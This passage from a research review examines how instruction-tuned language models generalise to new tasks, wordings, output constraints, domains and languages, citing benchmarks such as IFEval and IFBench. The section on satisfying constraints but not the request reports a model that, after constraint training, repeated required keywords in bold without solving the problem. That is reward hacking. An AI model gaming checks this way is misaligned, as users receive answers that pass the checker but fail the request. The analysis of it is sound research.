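Wang, Mishra and colleagues found that with human-written data, scores on unseen tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks. But real tasks differ in difficulty, subject and quality, so it is hard to tell what additional tasks contribute.

Zhang, Wang and Charton (2024), in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks*, avoided this problem with an artificial task. Each instruction is a rule for changing a string of letters. For example, replacing the first "iss" with "art" turns "mississippi" into "martissippi". They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a million examples, varied the number of different rules, and tested the models on unseen rules.

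Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples of each rule. Models trained on at least 1,000 rules always did, even with only a handful of examples of each. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules. Presumably a model can memorise what to do for a few rules, but when there are many, it is easier to learn the general procedure.

A sharp threshold may seem to conflict with the smooth logarithmic growth on real tasks. The two are compatible if real tasks draw on many skills, each with its own threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between $a$ and $b$ training tasks, the share of skills that a model has learned after $n$ tasks is

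$$S(n)=\frac{\log n-\log a}{\log b-\log a}$$

The average score would then rise smoothly even though the model learned each skill suddenly. This is only a possible explanation, since nobody can count the skills in a real benchmark.

The models needed varied rules as well as a large number of them. When Zhang and colleagues trained models only on rules about repeated letters, such as "aaabbbccc", the models could apply new rules of that type but scored zero on less regular ones. Adding rules about repeated groups, such as "abcabc", didn't help. After a third type, mirrored strings, was added, the models began to handle less regular rules, but only if they had trained on more than 500 rules.

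Variety in the inputs also mattered. In another experiment, the letters to be replaced appeared a fixed number of times in each training string, but anywhere from 1 to 20 times in the test strings. These are the accuracies on the test:

| Appearances in training strings | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 41% | 71% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 71% | 88% |
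| 20 | 0% | 7% | 28% | 73% |
| A mixture of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0% | 62% | 94% | 94% |

With 500 rules, varied strings made the difference between almost complete failure and 62% accuracy. They couldn't make up for having only 200 rules.

Pretrained models also benefited from varied instructions. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B to replace a word in a sentence and then encrypt the new word by shifting its letters along the alphabet. After training on too few different instructions, the model succeeded only when the sentence didn't contain the word to be replaced and could be copied unchanged. In a follow-up, *Only-IF* (2024), they trained Mistral 7B on 50,000 examples of applying an algebraic rule, such as $a^2-b^2=(a+b)(a-b)$, inside a longer expression. With the number of examples fixed, training on more rules improved results on unseen rules.

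These experiments support one of the earlier explanations for why Self-Instruct's score on the research tasks stopped rising so soon. The instructions GPT-3 generated may have been too unlike the benchmark's, much as more rules about repeated letters wouldn't have helped with irregular ones. Wang, Kordi and colleagues suggest something similar and recommend combining instruction data from different sources.

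An exact rule about letters is very different from a request for a travel plan, so the figure of 400 does not apply directly to real instructions. The importance of variety is more likely to carry over. It also fits the results of Bigoulaeva and colleagues. As their test tasks became less like the training tasks, their tuned models lost their advantage over base models that were given demonstrations.

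### New wording

Rewording an instruction can lower a model's performance, even though this should be the easiest of the five changes to handle because the right answer stays the same. For *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2023), Sun, Shaib and Wallace collected 319 instructions that researchers and practitioners had written for more than 80 benchmark tasks, and compared them with wordings the models had seen in training. The models consistently did worse on the new wordings, sometimes substantially. Scores also varied widely between instructions that meant the same thing.

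A benchmark that uses one wording per task can therefore be misleading. If a model scores 80, 75 and 40 with three equally good wordings, a test that uses only the first won't reveal the score of 40.

Instruction datasets differ in how often they present the same task in different wordings. Kung and Peng estimate that T0's training data has about ten instructions for each of its 39 tasks, whereas the version of Super-NaturalInstructions they list has 756 tasks with one definition each. Self-Instruct gives each task one instruction, but its overlap filter lets paraphrases through if they share few words. Letting them through is a weakness if the aim is to collect different tasks, but it might make the model less sensitive to wording.

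### Do tuned models use the instruction at all?

Kung and Peng question whether models learn to follow instructions or just what answers look like. They trained a T5 model on altered versions of Super-NaturalInstructions. In one experiment, they replaced the definition of each classification task with a list of the permitted labels, and they removed the definition for most other tasks. The model did almost as well as one trained and tested with the full definitions, whether it had 10 training examples per task or 800.

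They later repeated this with the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA:

| Definitions in training and testing | Classification accuracy | ROUGE-L on free-text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| Simplified or removed | 56.6 | 45.8 |

A second experiment kept the definitions but included a solved example in each training prompt that had the right kind of input and output but an incorrect answer. With up to 50 training examples per task, the model did almost as well as one trained with correct solved examples. With 200, the model trained with correct solved examples did slightly better.

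Kung and Peng conclude that much of the gain from instruction tuning may come from superficial patterns such as the output format. Their random-guessing baseline supports this well for small amounts of training data. But their tests with altered instructions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the prompts described each task twice, in a definition and in demonstrations. The prompt still contained one or two correct demonstrations when the researchers removed the definition, and it still contained the definition when they made the demonstration wrong.

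Write $T$ for the definition, $D$ for the demonstrations and $x$ for the input. If the demonstrations already make the task clear, then

$$p(y\mid T,D,x)\approx p(y\mid D,x)$$

and removing $T$ costs little, even for a model that understands it perfectly. A person who saw the labels "positive" and "negative" and two labelled film reviews wouldn't need a definition either.

The definition experiment also used the same kind of prompt for training and testing. The models trained without definitions never had to read one, so their scores show that definitions weren't necessary. A better way to find out whether a model trained on real instructions uses them is to change only the test prompts. Kung and Peng did this with Alpaca. Its classification accuracy fell by only 3.4 points, but its free-text answers got much worse, as noted earlier, so it did use the definitions.

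Rewording an instruction can change a tuned model's answer. This is further evidence that tuned models do not ignore what they are told to do, though it does not show that they interpret instructions as a person would.

In a test that bears directly on in-context learning, Kung and Peng gave wrong demonstrations to three models, one trained with correct demonstrations, one with wrong ones and one with none. All three did worse than when they were given correct demonstrations. Most of the large drops were on analogy-completion tasks, where the demonstration helps to show which relation to use. So even the model trained without demonstrations responded to the link between input and output in a demonstration. Self-Instruct also trains without demonstrations, though it uses a much larger model and different data.

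Kung and Peng tested no model above seven billion parameters, and they note that pretrained models may already understand instructions to some degree. If so, tuning could look superficial because the models already had the deeper ability. Wang, Kordi and colleagues believe something similar about GPT-3.

### New constraints on the output

People often ask for an answer in a particular form, such as a summary in three sentences or an email that avoids a certain word. The best-known test of whether models follow such instructions is IFEval, which Jeffrey Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has 541 prompts with one to three constraints each, drawn from 25 types that a short program can check.

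IFEval's short public list of constraint types is easy to train for. Nvidia's report on its Nemotron-4 model, for example, describes making training data with constraints of those types. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types of constraint. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires every nth word to be in French. The 300 prompts combine these constraints with requests from real chatbot conversations withheld from public release.

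The two benchmarks give very different pictures of Tülu 3, an eight-billion-parameter model with a well-documented training process. The table also includes AlpacaEval, which measures the general quality of answers:

| Version of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Then preference training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Then reinforcement learning (released version) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
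| Preference training, then reinforcement learning on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

After instruction tuning alone, the model scored 52 points lower on the new constraints than on the 25 familiar ones. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute gaps like this to overfitting, in which models learn the familiar constraints rather than a general skill. However, they deliberately chose difficult new constraints, so even a model trained on neither set would show some of the gap.

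Their training experiments distinguish better between the two explanations. They used reinforcement learning to train models on 29 further constraints plus 5 to 25 of the IFEval types. Including all 25 gave the best IFEval score but made little difference on IFBench, so practice with a particular constraint evidently helps most with that constraint.

Some of the skill transfers to new kinds of constraint. The 29 training constraints don't overlap with those in IFBench, yet training on them together with the IFEval types raised Tülu's IFBench score from 25.5 to 44.6. The IFEval score barely changed when training left out all constraints on upper and lower case, or all those on format, but it fell more when training left out constraints on length or keywords. *VerIF* (2025) similarly reports that reinforcement learning on five types of constraint improved performance on most of the other types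 in IFEval, though performance on the trained types improved more.

Models can do worse on a familiar constraint when it uses a number they weren't trained on. Models trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked at least as well as training on the test range alone.

For supervised training, variety in the data seems to matter more than quantity. In *Only-IF*, Zhang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. It scored 25.3 on IFEval with 20,000 examples and 24.7 with 80,000. When they replaced half of the 20,000 with examples from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, the score rose to 43.9. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that models trained on a full dataset did better on IFEval than models trained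 on selected subsets, although selection had helped with knowledge and answer quality. A small set of excellent examples may be enough to teach a model to answer questions, but it will leave out many constraints users could ask for.

### When a model satisfies the constraint but not the request

A program that checks whether an answer meets constraints doesn't check whether the answer is good. In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt was a word problem about a flower shop, and the answer also had to highlight at least six sections and include certain words, such as "shoulder" and "interview". After reinforcement learning on constraints, a model printed the required words over and over in bold and never solved the problem.

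This probably inflates the gain on IFBench. AlpacaEval scores fell from 33.5 to 21.3 during the same training, so the model's answers were getting worse overall. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for answer quality, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6. They describe the resulting loss on constraints as slight. The loss was moderate on IFEval, where the model still scored 86.1, but the IFBench score was only 30, so most of the 19-point gain on new constraints disappeared. This run may have been shorter than the one without the quality reward, which could explain part of the difference.

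Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 29 training constraints and tested it more widely:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 |

The last two benchmarks include requirements that a program can't easily check, such as tone or content, and another language model does much of the grading. The declines are small enough to be due to chance. The drop in answer length is clearer evidence that something went wrong. On held-out prompts, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 during training, and to 18 after longer training.

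Goldstein and colleagues then built training data in which most of the reward depends on what each section of a document says. Training on this data raised the AdvancedIF and ComplexBench scores by less than a point, and the answers didn't become drastically shorter. Some of the prompts attach constraints to particular sections of a document, and others apply them to the whole text. Training Qwen3-32B only on the section prompts raised its score on the whole-text prompts from 60.4 to 80.5, about two-thirds of the gain from training on both kinds, which raised it to 89.6. Training only on the whole-text prompts gave just under half of the corresponding gain on the section prompts.

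A similar pattern has appeared in training models to behave ethically. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models on cases that resembled one test of misbehaviour. The models did better on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though this training was much less like the test, which put the model itself in fictional dilemmas.

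### Are the new constraints still new?

When IFBench appeared in 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Later models do much better, with Grok 4.3 first at 83.3% and two others at 82.9% on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*. Some of this improvement must be real, but the 58 constraints have been public since 2025, so developers can now train models on them as they did on the original 25.

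*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) put 54 of the 58 constraints into conversations with four to ten user turns. The final answer had to satisfy every constraint stated in the conversation. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did this in 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. The study didn't include newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5.

Xu and colleagues trace the difficulty mainly to the number of constraints. With three constraints, most models passed about a third as often as with one. This drop is smaller than it would be if models satisfied each constraint independently. In that case, a model that satisfies each constraint with probability $p$ would satisfy $k$ of them with probability $p^k$, so a model that passes 41% of single-constraint tasks would pass only 7% of those with three, whereas a third of 41% is about 14%. The selection of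 tasks may explain the difference, since Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model could solve it at least once in eight attempts, which would have removed many combinations of conflicting constraints.

Pass rates were low even with one constraint, at 16% to 41%. Longer conversations didn't make the tasks harder, and models broke early instructions no more often than recent ones, so forgetting is not the main problem. But even the shortest conversations had four turns, so the experiment can't measure how much harder it is to follow a constraint in a conversation than in a single prompt. A language model had also reworded each constraint to sound like part of the conversation. Xu and colleagues note that when other researchers altered IFEval's own prompts, models' scores fell to varying degrees. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from the new wording and not from the constraints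 themselves.

Reasoning before answering raised the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5's score from 22.3% to 37.6%. A model that can plan and check its answer doesn't need training on every constraint.

### New subject domains

Changing the subject from films to medicine leaves the form of a task intact but may require different knowledge. Kang and colleagues tested how much general instruction tuning helps with biomedicine. The first column below gives average scores over ten biomedical datasets with five demonstrations in the prompt. The second leaves out a set of yes/no questions, for reasons that will become clear:

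| Model | Instruction tuning | All ten datasets | Without the yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | None | 43.9 | 38.7 |
| LLaMA-65B | General, written by itself (Dromedary) | 45.1 | 39.9 |
| LLaMA-65B | General, written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 (Alpaca) | 46.4 | 41.3 |
| MPT-30B | None | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| MPT-30B | General | 39.6 | 37.3 |
| MPT-30B | Biomedical, written by itself | 48.4 | 43.2 |

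Kang and colleagues conclude from the LLaMA results that general tuning has only a marginal effect in specialised domains. Their MPT-30B results suggest that this conclusion is too strong, since general tuning raised that model's score by 9.4 points. More than half of that gain came from the yes/no questions, on which the base model scored only 8.8. Random guessing would score far higher, so the base model can't have been answering "yes" or "no" most of the time. General tuning largely corrected this problem, which had little to do with medicine.

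Without the yes/no questions, general tuning added between 1 and 5 points, while tuning on the model's own biomedical data added nearly 11. General tuning therefore helps somewhat in a new domain, but training within the domain helps more. The choice of demonstrations in the test somewhat favours the biomedical data.

The dataset of patients' comments on drugs resembles the sentiment example at the start of this section. LLaMA-65B scored 52.9 on it before tuning, 43.5 as Alpaca and 24.3 as Dromedary, so general tuning can hurt performance on a familiar task in an unfamiliar domain. Demonstrations also lowered scores. After training on its own biomedical data, MPT-30B scored 65.8 with no demonstrations, 54.6 with one and 32.8 with five. The base model's score also fell, from 35.0 to 11.4, so training on prompts without demonstrations was not the cause.

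Most of the improvement in biomedicine seems to come from knowledge that the base model already had. Kang and colleagues gave MPT-30B five abstracts found by searching PubMed, a database of medical research, while it wrote its training answers. After training, its average zero-shot score was 34.6, compared with 33.7 without the abstracts and 25.2 before any training. With a single abstract, the score was only 29.7, probably because the search often returned something irrelevant. Performance also rose sharply with the first 100 training examples, which were mostly the human-written seeds.

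General data can help a specialist model too. In *Only-IF*, Zhang and colleagues trained a code model, DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, on 20,000 coding examples. When they replaced 2,000 of these with general instructions from Alpaca, the average score on coding benchmarks rose from 64.2 to 67.1. A model trained on 75,000 coding examples scored only 66.4. Replacing 5,000 instead of 2,000 removed nearly all of the benefit.

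One claim is that variety helps the model understand what each problem asks for. The evidence is thin because almost all the improvement was on HumanEval, where the model solved about ten more of the 164 problems. On MBPP, the other benchmark, the score fell from 75.7 to 75.4, and it changed by less than a point on a stricter version of the same problems.

### New languages

In *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (2024), Shaham, Herzig and colleagues tested transfer between languages by tuning the same multilingual base model on different languages and comparing the results. Tuning in a single language often improved a model's ability to follow instructions in others. Adding 40 examples in other languages to an English training set substantially improved multilingual performance, even in languages those examples didn't cover.

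Forty examples can't teach a model a language, so the model must have learned these languages in pretraining. The extra examples may mainly teach it to extend its habit of answering to every language. If so, transfer should be weak for languages that the base model handles poorly. This fits the results of Bigoulaeva and colleagues, whose base and tuned models both did poorly with Scottish Gaelic.

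Scores on existing multilingual benchmarks are harder to interpret. In the LLaMA experiments described earlier, tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions raised the score on TyDiQA's 11 languages, but it also trains the model to give short answers, which score well on TyDiQA. The gain may come more from the shorter answers than from better multilingual ability.

### Rare instructions

The five kinds of novelty concern what was missing from the tuning data, while the earlier prediction by Wang, Kordi and colleagues concerns pretraining. They expect Self-Instruct to help less with instructions that are rare in the pretraining text. They base this on two earlier studies; one linked reasoning performance to how often terms appear in pretraining, and the other found that models struggle to learn rare facts.

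The way Self-Instruct generates data is another reason to expect this. GPT-3 wrote the instructions with a low top-p, which tends to filter out unusual requests, so rare instructions are probably scarce in the tuning data as well as in pretraining.

In the experiments with strings, Zhang and colleagues kept the number of examples at a million but made some rules much more common than others. With 1,000 rules in total, accuracy on new rules fell steeply once the distribution became too uneven, but the unevenness hardly mattered with 10,000 or more. A large and varied dataset can therefore include many rare instructions without much loss of accuracy on new ones. But these models had no pretraining, so the experiments don't test what Wang, Kordi and colleagues predicted.

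A direct test would need a model whose pretraining text is public, such as OLMo, so that researchers could estimate how common each kind of task is. It would also need to compare the tuned model's zero-shot scores with the base model's scores when given demonstrations. Suppose a base model scores 5 on both a common task and a rare one when it gets only the instruction, because it never stops writing. With demonstrations, it scores 60 on the common task and 30 on the rare one. After tuning, it scores 58 and 28 without demonstrations, so tuning has brought out almost everything the base model could do on both tasks. The zero-shot gain is still 53 points on the common task and 23 on the rare one, because the rare task is harder for the model. If researchers compared only zero-shot scores, this difference would seem to confirm the prediction that tuning helps more on common tasks.

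If gains were still smaller for rare tasks when measured against the base model with demonstrations, the tuning itself would be the cause. A base model with a few good examples in its prompt would then be a better choice for those tasks than a model trained with Self-Instruct.
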